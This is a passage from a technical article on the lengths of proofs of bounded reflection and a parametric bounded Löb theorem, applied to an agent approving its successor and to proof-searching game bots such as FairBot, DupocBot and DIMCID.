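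The construction used to prove Con(n) also gives bounded reflection directly. In proving Con(n), T first proves that every line of every proof of at most n symbols is true in the sense of Tr_n. So if φ has such a proof, φ is true in this sense. T can also prove that φ is true in this sense if and only if φ, and so obtains □_n φ → φ. If φ has more than n symbols, T can refute □_n φ by comparing lengths. The proof of bounded reflection therefore has length polynomial in n, with the same polynomial for every φ. This result is an inference from the lemmas Pudlák uses to prove his theorem, which is about finite consistency.

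This also gives A1 a much shorter way to approve all of A0's actions. Applying bounded reflection to each possible action b would still require a separate proof for every b, and there can be exponentially many. With Tr_n, A1 can prove a single general statement, that every sentence with a proof of at most n symbols is true, and then treat b as a variable. If A0 does b, then "A0 does b → G" has a proof within the limit and is therefore true. This sentence is true exactly when the formula "A0 does z → G" is true with z set to b, and T needs to prove the equivalence for this formula only once. A1 concludes that G holds, whatever b is. The whole argument has polynomial length.

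Another route uses only the theorem about finite consistency. Let T′ be the theory T with ¬φ as an additional axiom. If T has a proof of φ with at most n symbols, T′ has a proof of a contradiction that is only slightly longer, with at most n + c symbols. By Pudlák's theorem, T′ has a short proof that it has no proof of a contradiction within that length. So T′ proves that φ has no proof in T of at most n symbols. Since a proof in T′ is a proof in T from the assumption ¬φ, T proves "if ¬φ, then ¬□_n φ", which is equivalent to □_n φ → φ. This argument is also an inference from the published theorem. Its advantage is that it carries the linear bound over to bounded reflection for any fixed φ, if T has finitely many axioms. However, the constant depends on φ, so the bound is not uniform across all of A0's possible actions.

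Published work on reflection comes close to these results. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* defines finite reflection principles for sentences stating that some number of limited length passes a quick test. The goal in the two-register example can be stated in this form, but many goals cannot. Pudlák uses these principles to state a conjecture about what weaker theories can prove, but gives no upper bound on the length of T's own proofs of them.

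Verbrugge and Visser's result for a theory weaker than PA covers every sentence φ, and its proof also uses definable cuts. Their theory can prove the existence only of objects at most polynomially longer than the input, so the proofs of bounded reflection that it shows to exist must have polynomial length.

### When the axioms are less convenient

The length of proofs of bounded reflection depends on which axioms a theory has, as well as on what it can prove. Pudlák's example assumes the unproved conjecture that for every theory S there is a consistent theory U whose finite consistency statements have no polynomial-length proofs in S. Let S′ be S plus, for every string, an axiom stating that the string is not a proof of a contradiction in U. S can already prove each of these axioms by calculation, so S′ has the same theorems as S.

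Now suppose that S′ had polynomial-length proofs of its own finite consistency. Each proof could use only polynomially many of the new axioms, so S could replace those axioms with their proofs and would then have polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of S′. S could also infer the finite consistency of U from that of S′. If U had a short proof of a contradiction, S could confirm this by calculation, but one of the new axioms of S′ contradicts it, so S′ would have a fairly short proof of a contradiction too. S would therefore have polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of U, contrary to the conjecture. So an agent whose theory extends PA with an arbitrary list of axioms cannot simply assume that the polynomial bound holds.

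An agent may also want to approve a successor that uses a stronger theory than its own. No one knows whether PA has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of PA + Con(PA), the theory that adds PA's consistency as an axiom. Pudlák conjectures that it does not, and a proof of his conjecture would also show that P ≠ NP.

PA has short proofs of the finite consistency of some smaller extensions of itself. In *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, Anton Freund and Fedor Pakhomov add to PA a weakened consistency statement, which says that for every x, if a certain function F has a value at x, then a part of PA that grows with x is consistent. PA does not prove this statement, by a version of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so the extended theory is strictly stronger than PA. The statement is weaker than Con(PA) because F grows so fast that PA cannot prove that F has a value everywhere.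 But PA can prove that F has a value at any given n, and Freund and Pakhomov show that it can do so with a proof of polynomial length. They also prove that if F has a value at n, the extended theory has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols. PA therefore has polynomial-length proofs of the extended theory's finite consistency.

### Lengths for two limits

The table compares the lengths of proofs of bounded reflection for limits of 100 and 1,000,000 symbols. The exhaustive list assumes an alphabet of 50 symbols. The constant of 1,000 in the other two rows is illustrative. The quadratic bound is also illustrative, since Pudlák does not specify the power of n for PA.

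| Method | n = 100 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive list | over 10^170 symbols | over 10^1,698,970 symbols |
| Quadratic bound, 1,000 · n² | 10^7 symbols | 10^15 symbols |
| Linear bound, 1,000 · n | 10^5 symbols | 10^9 symbols |

At one byte per symbol, the linear proof for n = 1,000,000 would take a gigabyte and the quadratic proof a thousand terabytes. A large data centre can store either, but no physical device could hold the exhaustive list even for n = 100. This would still be true if the constant were a thousand times larger.

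However, the constants matter a great deal to an agent with a particular budget. Reasoning in T about proofs first requires defining formulas, proofs and lists of values in the language of arithmetic, and these definitions do not get shorter when n is small. The true length for n = 100 could therefore be well above the linear figure in the table. In *Goedel's Second*, Friedman (2017) writes that he was already trying in 1979 to find actual numbers for formal systems close to mathematical practice. He calls the state of that work "rather unclear" and regards it as important future research.

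## The least that bounded reflection can cost

Pudlák's construction gives proofs of bounded reflection of manageable length, but Löb's argument limits how short such proofs can be. For n = 1,000,000, for example, T cannot prove □_n φ → φ in a few hundred symbols for every φ. If it could, A1 could trust a successor with that limit with very little extra proof. Löb's derivation failed with a single limit n because the proofs inside the boxes grew longer than n. It can be completed if the self-referential sentence uses a smaller limit, which leaves room for those proofs to grow.

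### Löb's derivation with every length counted

Suppose T proves □_n φ → φ with a proof of m symbols. Let a be a limit smaller than n, and let ψ be a sentence that amounts to "if ψ has a proof of at most a symbols, then φ". As before, e(a) is the length of the proof T needs to confirm that a given proof of length a exists. Let s be an overhead large enough to cover all the small additions to proof length, such as those from constructing ψ, joining two proofs, and writing the digits of a and n.

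| Line | T proves | Reason | Length of T's proof, at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ → (□_a ψ → φ) | construction of ψ | s |
| 2 | □_a ψ → □_{a+s}(□_a ψ → φ) | distribution | s |
| 3 | □_a ψ → □_{e(a)} □_a ψ | checking | s |
| 4 | □_a ψ → □_{a+e(a)+s} φ | distribution, from lines 2 and 3 | s |
| 5 | □_a ψ → □_n φ | a + e(a) + s is at most n | s |
| 6 | □_a ψ → φ | line 5 and bounded reflection | m + s |
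| 7 | ψ | line 6 and the construction of ψ | m + s |
| 8 | □_a ψ | m + s is at most a, so T can confirm the proof in line 7 | e(m + s) |
| 9 | φ | lines 6 and 8 | m + s + e(m + s) |

The subscripts on the boxes are the lengths of the proofs that the formulas refer to. The last column gives the lengths of the proofs that someone would have to write down. In the first five lines the two can differ enormously. T has a short proof that any two proofs combine into a third of a certain length, even if those proofs have a million symbols each. The m symbols are added only at line 6, where the derivation uses bounded reflection. Line 7 then gives an actual proof of ψ, and T verifies that proof in line 8.

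The derivation works under two conditions:

- a + e(a) + s ≤ n, so that the proof of φ in line 4 falls within the limit that bounded reflection covers.
- m + s ≤ a, so that the proof of ψ in line 7 falls within ψ's own limit.

If both hold, T proves φ in roughly m + e(m) symbols.

The rules for combining and confirming proofs come from *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, and Pudlák counts lengths similarly when φ is a contradiction. The version in the table, for a single n and any φ, is an inference that combines the two sources. In Pudlák's case, the overhead is at most a fixed power of log n. For other sentences, it also grows with the length of φ, because ψ contains φ.

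### Either the trust is redundant or it is costly

For a given n and the largest a that meets the first condition, the proof of bounded reflection either meets the second condition or is too long to do so.

If m + s ≤ a, the derivation goes through and φ has a proof of roughly m + e(m) symbols. Since m is smaller than a, this is less than a + e(a), so the proof fits within the limit n. A0 could have found it, and A1 could have written it down without trusting anyone. A proof that φ is trustworthy may still be somewhat shorter than a proof of φ, but not by much if checking a proof takes few symbols. With e(a) = 10a, the proof of φ has at most about 11m symbols, so the proof of bounded reflection is at least about an eleventh as long as the shortest proof of φ.

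If φ has no proof within the limit, the second condition must fail, so m is greater than a − s. Every proof of bounded reflection for φ, by whatever method, is therefore longer than a − s. A1 needs reassurance about the sentences that have no proof within the limit. In the register example, one of them is 3 · 5 = 12. If T is consistent, it has no proof of this equation at all, so the reassurance requires a proof longer than a − s.

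A short proof would do harm. Suppose that A0 considers 3 and 5 before any other pair, and that T has a short proof of bounded reflection for the sentence "if A0 writes 3 and 5, then G". By the derivation, T also has a proof of this sentence within A0's limit. A0 finds that proof, writes 3 and 5, and misses the goal, so T has proved a false sentence. So if T proves only truths, A1 cannot base confidence about this action on a short proof.

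A1 would use one general statement to cover all of A0's actions, but the lower bound for a single unprovable sentence also applies to that statement, apart from a small overhead. If T had a short proof that every sentence with a proof of at most n symbols is true, applying this to 0 = 1 would give a short proof of Con(n).

The lower bound applies only to approving A0 by bounded reflection. Approving it another way, for example by running its search, may take a shorter proof than Con(n) does if the search ends early, but the Vingean principle excludes this.

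When φ is 0 = 1, bounded reflection is the finite consistency statement, and the derivation gives a lower bound on proofs of Con(n). The derivation requires only that T has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols, so the bound can hold even if T is inconsistent. Pudlák describes a kind of theory, studied most influentially by the logician Rohit Parikh, that adds a new property to arithmetic. The added axioms are that 0 has the property, that x + 1 has it whenever x does, and that some enormous number lacks it. One could derive a contradiction by counting up to that number, but if the number is large enough, every proof of a contradiction is too long for anyone to write down. Con(n) is then true, and the lower bound applies, for every n that could matter in practice.

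### The published lower bounds

Pudlák obtains his lower bounds on proofs of Con(n) from a lemma with the same structure. Suppose T can confirm any proof of n symbols with a proof of at most f(n) symbols, and T can prove that it can do so. Then, up to a constant factor, every proof of Con(n) has at least f⁻¹(n) symbols, where f⁻¹(n) is the length of a proof that takes n symbols to confirm. So f corresponds to e, the length needed for checking.

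His self-referential sentence states that it has no proof of at most a given length. This is what ψ becomes when φ is 0 = 1, because "if ψ has a proof that short, then 0 = 1" means that ψ has no such proof. If T is consistent, ψ has no proof of at most a symbols. But a proof of Con(n) gives a proof of ψ that is only slightly longer, so the proof of Con(n) must have nearly a symbols.

If a theory has enough arithmetic and a computer can check its proofs efficiently, the work of checking a proof is at most polynomial in the proof's length a. This gives the lower bound that Friedman and Pudlák proved, n^ε for some ε > 0. If the work grows as a^k, then ε is about 1/k, so ε is unspecified when k is.

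Pudlák's best lower bound is a constant times n/(log n)², for proofs that may use Rosser's C-rule. By the lemma, a bound of this size corresponds to a checking cost of about a(log a)². A linear checking cost would give a linear lower bound, such as n/11 when e(a) = 10a. For n = 1,000,000, n/(log n)² is about 2,500 (using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constants), whereas n/11 is about 90,000. The bounds differ only because they use different checking costs. Pudlák proves his, while the linear one is an assumption. In *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, he remarks that finding shorter proofs of certain true sentences would give a larger lower bound.

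Even the weaker bound implies impractically long proofs when n is very large. In 2018 the mathematician Timothy Chow raised the statement that PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than 2^1000 symbols, and said that good bounds would help answer his questions about it. Urquhart (2018), in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, pointed him to Pudlák's bound of n/(log n)². With n = 2^1000, log n is 1,000, so a proof would need about 2^1000/1,000², or roughly 10^295, symbols if the constant is not tiny. PA does prove the statement, but the proof is too long for anyone to write down.

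The published bounds concern finite consistency, but adding ¬φ to T as an axiom extends them to any other sentence φ that T cannot prove, as it did for the upper bound. A proof of □_n φ → φ in T lets T + ¬φ prove its own finite consistency up to a limit somewhat below n, and Pudlák's bound applies to that proof. This extension is again an inference, and its constants depend on φ. The derivation in the table is more informative because it also covers sentences that T can prove only with long proofs.

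### How the checking cost sets the strength of the obstacle

If e(a) = 10a and n = 1,000,000, the first condition is 11a + s ≤ 1,000,000, which holds for a up to about 90,900. If the overhead is a few hundred symbols, a proof of bounded reflection for an unprovable sentence needs at least about 90,000 symbols. The limit on A0's proofs is therefore at most about eleven times the length of the shortest argument that could justify trusting them.

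If e(a) = a^16, an exponent that reappears in work on agents with a proof budget, and n = 10^48, then a can be at most 999, because 1,000^16 = 10^48. A limit with 49 digits therefore only requires m to be at least about 1,000 symbols, which is less than a page. Even this assumes that the overhead s is much smaller than 1,000, which is doubtful because s includes code numbers, the digits of n and the proofs of the general rules. If s is 1,000 or more, the bound doesn't constrain m.

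The table shows the largest a for several checking costs, leaving out the overhead and using base-2 logarithms. The least possible m is this number minus the overhead.

| Checking cost e(a) | Largest a for n = 1,000,000 | Largest a for n = 10^48 |
|---|---|---|
| 10a | 90,909 | about 9 × 10^46 |
| a(log a)² | about 6,200 | about 5 × 10^43 |
| a² | 999 | about 10^24 |
| a^16 | 2 | 999 |

The length of the check has this effect because line 3 involves both a proof of ψ and a second proof confirming that the first exists, and both must fit within n. If the second proof can be short, ψ's limit can be a sizeable fraction of n, and the derivation applies unless the proof of bounded reflection is longer than that limit. If the second proof must be long, it takes up nearly all of n, and ψ can refer only to very short proofs.

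A cruder form of the argument gives a much weaker bound. Instead of ψ, it uses a program that searches all proofs up to some length for a prediction of its own output and then does the opposite. To derive a contradiction, T has to reproduce the whole search, whereas with ψ it has to confirm just one proof. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so a limit of n forces m only to something like log n, which is about 160 for n = 10^48.

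Critch expects e to be at most proportional to the length of the proof for practical theorem provers. A proof can have a code whose length is proportional to its own. If each line also records which earlier lines it uses, checking the line only requires comparing strings, which takes time proportional to their length. Abbreviations can be checked the same way if the proof records where each one occurs.

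This estimates the work a computer has to do, whereas e counts the symbols in a proof in T that the computation succeeds. Pudlák's chapter connects the two through a record of the computation, written as a string of zeros and ones. Each condition for a correct record involves only a fixed number of bits. T proves the conditions one by one and combines them. There are polynomially many conditions, so the whole proof has polynomial length.

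The exponent can grow quickly. Suppose the checker takes a² steps on a proof of a symbols. A record of its memory at every step could have a^4 symbols, because each of the a² steps may use up to a² cells of memory. If T's proof copies out the entire record each time it verifies one symbol, it has about a^8 symbols. These figures are illustrative, and a more careful encoding would avoid most of the growth. A high exponent therefore need not mean that the theory itself is unusual.

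A designer could not shorten the proofs that trust requires just by choosing a proof format that is hard to check. That choice would weaken the lower bound, but A1 would still have to find a short proof, and the shortest known proofs of bounded reflection have the polynomial length of Pudlák's construction. For theories with finitely many axioms, and proofs that may use the C-rule, this construction is close to the best possible, since its length is linear and exceeds the lower bound by only a factor of a constant times (log n)². For PA, the published bounds leave a gap between a lower bound of n^ε and an upper bound that is an unspecified power of n.

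### Statements that are cheap to prove but do not help

The statement that T has a proof of Con(n), written □Con(n), can take fewer symbols to prove than Con(n) itself, but A1 would again need reflection to get from □Con(n) to Con(n). T can prove □Con(n) for every n, as it can for bounded reflection in general, and Pudlák shows that the proof's length need only be proportional to the number of digits in n. For n = 10^48, that is a few pages if the constants are moderate.

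T cannot avoid the lower bound by proving consistency once for a whole range of limits. If T could prove Con(x) for every x in a definable cut, the kind of initial segment used to build short proofs, it could then prove Con(n) by proving that n belongs to the cut, in a number of symbols proportional to (log n)². For large n this is less than n^ε, which the lower bound rules out. So for every definable cut, it is consistent with T that T has a contradiction whose length lies in the cut.

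Adding Con(T) to T as an axiom gives a stronger theory that proves each Con(n) by substitution. A parent with this theory could therefore use a short proof to vouch for the finite consistency of a successor that uses T. It could not do the same for a successor that shares its stronger theory, because the lower bound applies to that theory as well.

### What a long proof of consistency is worth

*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers these lengths from the viewpoint of a sceptic named Ulphia. She doubts that the unrestricted consistency of PA means anything, but she accepts as meaningful the statement that any contradiction in PA has more than n symbols, for some n of feasible size. If she trusts some system S, a proof of this statement in S, with n near the limit of what is feasible, should convince her that looking for a contradiction in PA is a waste of time. Pudlák and others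 conjecture that for suitably weak systems S, the length of the shortest such proof grows faster than any polynomial in n. In that case, any proof short enough to show her would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself.

When T proves its own finite consistency, the known bounds do not settle whether the proof is longer than the contradictions it excludes. With e(a) = 10a and n = 1,000,000, the proof needs at least about 90,000 symbols, which is less than n. With the illustrative constant of 1,000 used earlier for Pudlák's linear construction, it would have 10^9 symbols, far more than n. Ulphia has a further reason for doubt, since she would already have to trust T to rely on the proof. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* points out that a consistency proof is useless in a theory one does not already believe to be consistent. A1 acts on T's proofs anyway, so it only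 needs the proof to be short enough to find and read, and these bounds do not settle whether it is.

### Levine's problem

In September 2026 Levine posed an open problem about proof lengths in Löb's theorem. Fix a proof system, a way of coding formulas as numbers, and a formula for provability. Suppose that the system proves □P → P in at most k symbols, where □ places no limit on proof length. By Löb's theorem it also proves P. Levine asks for the least function F such that P always has a proof of at most F(k, |P|) symbols, where |P| is the length of P.

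The length-counted derivation suggests an upper bound on F. Without a limit inside the box, the first condition disappears, and the derivation gives a proof of P with roughly k + e(k) symbols, plus an overhead that depends on |P|. F also cannot be much smaller than k, because adding a line or two to any proof of P gives a proof of □P → P. So if e(k) is 10k, F lies between about k and 11k for short sentences. If e(k) is k^16, the range is too wide to be useful. These limits, which are inferred from the rules and bounds above, make a polynomial answer plausible for standard systems but do not give the constants.

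Levine asks for a polynomial upper bound with explicit constants for at least one standard system. He writes that this would turn the Löbian argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget", because one could then say how many symbols suffice for a given sentence. Such a bound would also help with A1's problem. It would probably require explicit values for the checking cost and the overhead, and those values would show whether the least cost of bounded reflection, for a particular limit on A0's proofs, is 90,000 symbols or negligible.

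The first application Levine proposes is to FairBot, the program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Critch proved that two copies cooperate once their limit on proof length is large enough, but the theorem does not give the threshold. To find it, one would first have to show that a specific system, with a specific coding, can prove certain comparisons between growing functions that Critch's argument relies on. Levine also suggests starting with a computation that takes a weak proof system and two given agents, searches all proofs up to increasing limits, and records the smallest limit at which the agents cooperate. Repeating this for a family of pairs would give a first indication of whether the threshold grows polynomially with the length of the agents' code.

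## Löb's theorem for agents with a proof budget

The length-counted derivation deals with one limit n at a time, and the sentence φ does not depend on n. Programs that reason about each other need a more general version that lets φ vary with n. For example, two copies of FairBot can run with any proof budget, and changing the budget changes which programs the sentence "both copies cooperate" is about.

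Barasz and five co-authors (2014) analysed FairBot and a class of related programs on the assumption that they could search proofs of any length. MIRI, the research institute where Critch worked, later recalled that some readers objected that not all the results might carry over to finite computations. Critch could not answer them by citing Pudlák's work on finite consistency because, as he explains in a note to *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, statements about his agents often mention the lengths of the proofs being written about them. He therefore proved a version of Löb's theorem in which the statement and the length limit vary together. The result appeared as a preprint in 2016 and in a journal as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch, 2019).

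### The statement

Let p(k) be a formula with one free variable k, such as "two copies of FairBot with budget k cooperate". Each value of k gives a separate statement p(1), p(2), p(3) and so on. Let f be a computable function that sets the limit on proof length for each k. The simplest choice is f(k) = k.

The theorem in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* requires f to grow fast enough compared with the checking cost e. For every constant c, f(k) must be greater than e(c · log k) once k is large enough. Under this condition:

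Let □_{f(k)} p(k) mean that p(k) has a proof in the theory T of length at most f(k), where f is a computable function that grows fast enough with k. If T proves that □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k) holds for all k, then there is a number K such that T proves that p(k) holds for all k > K.

The premise is a single sentence about all k, with a single proof. It is not enough for T to prove each instance separately.

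If e(a) = 10a, the growth condition requires f to outgrow every multiple of log k. If e(a) = a^16, f must outgrow every multiple of (log k)^16. The function f(k) = k satisfies both requirements. It would fail if checking a proof took exponentially many symbols, because with e(a) = 2^a and base-2 logarithms, e(c · log k) is k^c.

Without a growth condition, the theorem would be false. Suppose f(k) = 100 and p(k) is 0 = 1 for every k. The premise is then that 0 = 1 is true if it has a proof of at most 100 symbols. T can prove this by checking every candidate proof of that length, so the theorem would imply that T proves 0 = 1.

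### What differs from the argument for a single limit

The self-referential sentence now also depends on k. Critch uses a formula ψ(k) for which T proves, for all k at once:

ψ(k) ↔ (□_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k)).

The limit g(k) takes the place of a in the derivation for a single n. It must grow faster than every multiple of log k, but slowly enough for e(g(k)) to stay below f(k). If f(k) = k and e(a) = a^16, then g(k) = (log k)² works. In that case e(g(k)) is (log k)^32, which is less than k for every k above 2^256, or about 10^77.

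The derivation for a single n needed two conditions. The first, a + e(a) + s ≤ n, kept the resulting proof of φ within the limit of bounded reflection. With g(k) in place of a and f(k) in place of n, the growth condition guarantees that the inequality holds for all large k.

The second condition was m + s ≤ a, where m is the length of the proof of bounded reflection. For a single n this could fail, and T could have a long proof of bounded reflection for a sentence it does not prove. When a single proof covers all large k, the condition holds for every large enough k. The premise gives T a proof, of some fixed length N, that ψ(k) holds for all large k. Substituting the binary numeral for a particular k adds at most about c · log k symbols, for some constant c, so ψ(k) has a proof of about N + c · log k symbols. Since g(k) grows faster than this, the proof fits within g(k) once k is large enough.

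T must also prove this step for all large k at once. Because N is fixed, T can verify the proof of the general statement by calculation, and can then prove that applying the statement to any numeral gives a proof of the stated length. T therefore proves □_{g(k)} ψ(k) for all large k, and p(k) follows.

### One proof for all budgets

Suppose A1 wants to approve A0 without fixing A0's budget in advance. Let p(k) be the sentence "A0 with budget k does b → G". A1 wants a single proof that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then p(k) is true. Such a proof would let A1 rely on A0's verdict about b at any budget.

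By Critch's theorem, a proof of any length of the general statement exists only if T also proves p(k) for every k above some K. At those budgets, A1 could then have established "A0 does b → G" without relying on A0.

This is compatible with Pudlák's construction, which gives a separate proof for each limit, with longer proofs for higher limits. A general proof would be much shorter for large budgets, but A1 can have one only for statements that T can prove anyway.

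When p(k) does not mention k, this follows from the ordinary Löb theorem, because reflection for every budget is then the same as unrestricted reflection. Critch's version closes a loophole by also covering statements that vary with the budget.

### Assumptions about the proof system

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, list four assumptions behind the theorem:

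- T can express every computable function.
- T can write the number k with about log k symbols.
- T has a way to abbreviate long expressions.
- T can confirm a proof of a symbols with a proof whose length is at most proportional to a.

PA satisfies the first. The second depends on how T writes numbers, and the theorem fails for f(k) = k if T does not satisfy it. If T had to write k as k copies of a symbol, any sentence p(k) that mentions k would have more than k symbols. No proof of p(k) could then fit within k symbols, and T could prove this by comparing lengths. The premise would therefore hold for every such p(k), even a false one such as "k = k and 0 = 1".

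The fourth assumption is stronger than the theorem needs. The growth condition allows any amount of checking effort e, as long as f grows fast enough to cover it.

### Could the threshold be infinite?

In *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, Stevens (2016) accepted that the theorem might be true and its proof correct, but doubted that it applied to programs one can run. He was writing in July about the fourth version of Critch's preprint, and the fifth followed a month later.

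His objection concerns nonstandard models of PA, which satisfy all of PA's axioms but contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. PA cannot rule out these models. In such a model, an object may count as a proof even though, seen from outside, it has infinitely many lines. Stevens gives the example of an axiom a_0 followed by statements a_1, a_2 and so on, each implied by the one before it. Three lines prove a_2, and a longer list proves a_1000. If K is a nonstandard number, the model also contains a "proof" of a_K.

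Stevens argued that an agent reasoning in PA cannot tell whether it is working in a nonstandard model. The threshold in Critch's theorem might therefore be nonstandard. Two copies of FairBot would then cooperate only after a search with a nonstandard number of steps, which no computer could finish.

However, an agent that searches for proofs writes out and checks finite strings rather than working inside a model. Even in the formula that Stevens quotes, the words "there is a threshold" stand outside the ⊢ sign, so the threshold K is an ordinary number. T's proof that p(k) holds for all k > K is a finite string containing the numeral for K. The objection would matter if the theorem said only that T proves "there is a threshold", because T can prove a statement of that form without proving p(k) for any particular k.

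Duclaux and colleagues later made this explicit by stating their version with a threshold in the ordinary natural numbers. They conclude that p(k) has an actual proof of at most k symbols for every k above that threshold. Stevens's objection does not apply to this version, but the threshold could still be far too large for any real program.

### A gap in the published proof

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a different problem, a gap in the published proof of Critch's theorem, and proposed a repair. Levine had asked another language model to write open problems in the mathematics of AI safety and Sol to audit them. Sol found the gap while checking the open problem about proof lengths in Löb's theorem. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis on 28 July.

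Levine calls the theorem's requirement "internal domination". One function dominates another if it is eventually larger, and "internal" most plausibly means that T itself has to prove this. The theorem's proof supports this reading. It shows in T that p(k) has a proof of about g(k) + e(g(k)) symbols, and then uses the premise, which covers proofs of at most f(k) symbols. To apply the premise, T must prove that f(k) is the larger number for all large k. The growth condition as stated guarantees that this is true, but T may be unable to prove a true statement about all k.

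An example shows that the gap matters. Assume that T is consistent, and define f in T by setting f(k) to 0 if some number below k codes a proof of a contradiction in T, and to k otherwise. Since T is consistent, f(k) is in fact always k, so f satisfies the growth condition.

Now let p(k) be "no number below k codes a proof of a contradiction in T". T can prove the premise of the theorem, because if p(k) is false, then f(k) = 0, and no proof has 0 symbols, so □_{f(k)} p(k) is false too. The theorem would then imply that, for some K, T proves "p(k) holds for all k > K", which amounts to proving that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T cannot do this. So the theorem is false if it requires only that f grows fast, and not that T can prove that f does.

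If T must also prove that f grows fast enough, the example no longer qualifies, because that proof would establish T's consistency. The example and this reading of Levine's term are inferences from the theorem and its proof.

The correction matters less when f(k) = k, as it is for FairBot. If e is an explicit polynomial, T has to prove that k eventually exceeds a certain power of log k, which PA can do by induction. T must also be able to prove that e bounds the work needed to check its own proofs. Finding an explicit threshold requires working out both facts for a particular proof system and way of coding formulas as numbers.

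### A machine-checked version

Duclaux and colleagues proved both facts for one system but did not calculate the threshold. They wrote their proof in Lean 4, a language whose checker verifies every step.

Their T is PA with two additional constants, c_C and c_D, for the actions "cooperate" and "defect". One extra axiom, stated in both orders, makes one constant 0 and the other 1 without specifying which. Proof length is the number of symbols, with numerals written in binary. Proofs are trees, and a formula counts each time it occurs in the tree. So there are only finitely many proofs of any given length, and a proof is never shorter than the sentence it proves.

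The theorem has been proved for f(k) = k. If T proves that □_k p(k) → p(k) for all k above some number, then there is a threshold above which every p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols. This version uses no abbreviations, and it replaces the assumption that checking a proof takes a linear number of symbols with a theorem. By that theorem, if some p(k) has a proof of n symbols, T can confirm this with a proof whose length is at most a degree-16 polynomial in n. T can also prove this general fact about itself.

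A bound of degree 16 is good enough for Löb's argument, though it is poor by the standards of practical proof checking. The argument only requires confirming proofs in T whose length is at most a fixed power of log k. Raising that length to the 16th power gives another fixed power of log k, and k grows faster than any such power.

About 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines of Lean prove the bound on checking, which the first version of the project assumed. Language models wrote most of the code, but the result does not depend on trusting them, because Lean checks every proof. A reader would still have to examine ten definitions, including those of proof length and of how the programs run, to confirm that the theorems describe what they are meant to describe.

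The threshold remains unknown because Duclaux and colleagues use Gödel's completeness theorem to show that some of the proofs exist, and the theorem gives no information about their length. They show that a sentence holds in every model of T, including nonstandard ones, and the theorem then guarantees that T has a finite proof of it. The nonstandard models that worried Stevens thus help to show that the proof exists.

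For a rough estimate of the threshold, suppose the proof that ψ(k) holds for all large k has N = 1,000,000 symbols, a value chosen for illustration. The argument requires g(k) to be at least N and k to be at least e(g(k)), so it can apply only when k is at least 10^7 if e(a) = 10a, or at least 10^96 if e(a) = a^16. p(k) might have a shorter proof that the argument misses, but proving that a threshold exists does not show that any physical agent could reach it.

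### FairBot and DupocBot

Duclaux and colleagues call FairBot with a proof budget of k symbols DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

Two copies each seem to wait for the other. With a proof budget, one might expect both to defect, because no proof of k symbols could contain an endless regress.

Let p(k) be "two copies of DupocBot with budget k cooperate". T can prove from the code, for all k at once, that a proof of p(k) within the budget makes both copies cooperate. This is the premise of Critch's theorem:

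T ⊢ for all k, □_k p(k) → p(k).

T proves p(k) for all k above some threshold. This general proof does not follow the regress step by step. It has a fixed length, and applying it to a given k adds about log k symbols. For large k, the resulting proof fits within k symbols, so both copies find a proof and cooperate.

DupocBot can also cooperate with programs that are not exact copies of itself. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, once k is large enough for the short proof that the program cooperates. It defects at every budget against a program that always defects. If T proves only true sentences, no opponent can defect while DupocBot cooperates, because DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates.

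These results support Critch's conclusion that unlimited computing resources are not the cause of Löbian behaviour, but they do not extend everything known about unbounded agents to bounded ones. In a note added to their paper in 2021, Barasz and his co-authors wrote that bounded analogues of its results "have yet to be proved".

The same argument can produce defection. CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Let p(k) now be "two copies of CupodBot with budget k defect". A proof of p(k) within the budget would make both copies defect, so T again proves the premise of the theorem. For large k, both copies find such a proof and defect.

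When DupocBot plays CupodBot with the same budget, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, at every budget. The axiom about c_C and c_D is symmetric, so swapping them throughout a proof gives another correct proof of the same length. The swap also turns the sentence DupocBot tries to prove into the one CupodBot tries to prove, so either both programs find a proof or neither does. If both did, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, which cannot happen if T proves only true statements. So neither finds a proof. This result settled a question that Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had left open in 2022.

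### DIMCID and the car

DIMCID stands for "defect if my cooperation implies your defection". It searches within its proof budget for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent defects. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues show that DIMCID defects against every program once DIMCID's budget is large enough, even against a program that always cooperates. One would expect it to cooperate with that program, and according to Duclaux and colleagues, Critch, Dennis and Russell gave this as an example.

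Suppose T has a proof that DIMCID defects. Then "If I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true whatever the opponent does, because its first half is false. Adding a line or two to the proof that DIMCID defects gives a proof of this implication. If the longer proof still fits within k symbols, DIMCID finds it and defects. T can therefore prove, for all k, that DIMCID defects if a proof somewhat shorter than k symbols shows that it defects. If f(k) is set slightly below k to allow for the added lines, Critch's theorem implies that T proves that DIMCID defects for all large k. DIMCID then finds a proof of the implication and defects, even against an opponent that would have cooperated.

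DupocBot also defects against DIMCID when the budgets are large. It would cooperate only if it found a proof that DIMCID cooperates, but DIMCID defects. This result answers another of the questions from 2022.

The car that chose the slow route can make the same mistake. Suppose it searches proofs of up to k characters, and let p(k) be the first sentence on its list, which predicts a later arrival by the fast route. T can prove from the car's code that if p(k) has a proof within that limit, then p(k) is true. By Critch's theorem, once k is large enough, the car finds such a proof and takes the slow route. The bound on the search, which JBlack raised as an objection, therefore does not protect the car at every limit. Nobody has calculated how large k must be for the car's proof system, so it is unknown whether a limit of one million characters protects it.

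## Proof budgets along a line of successors

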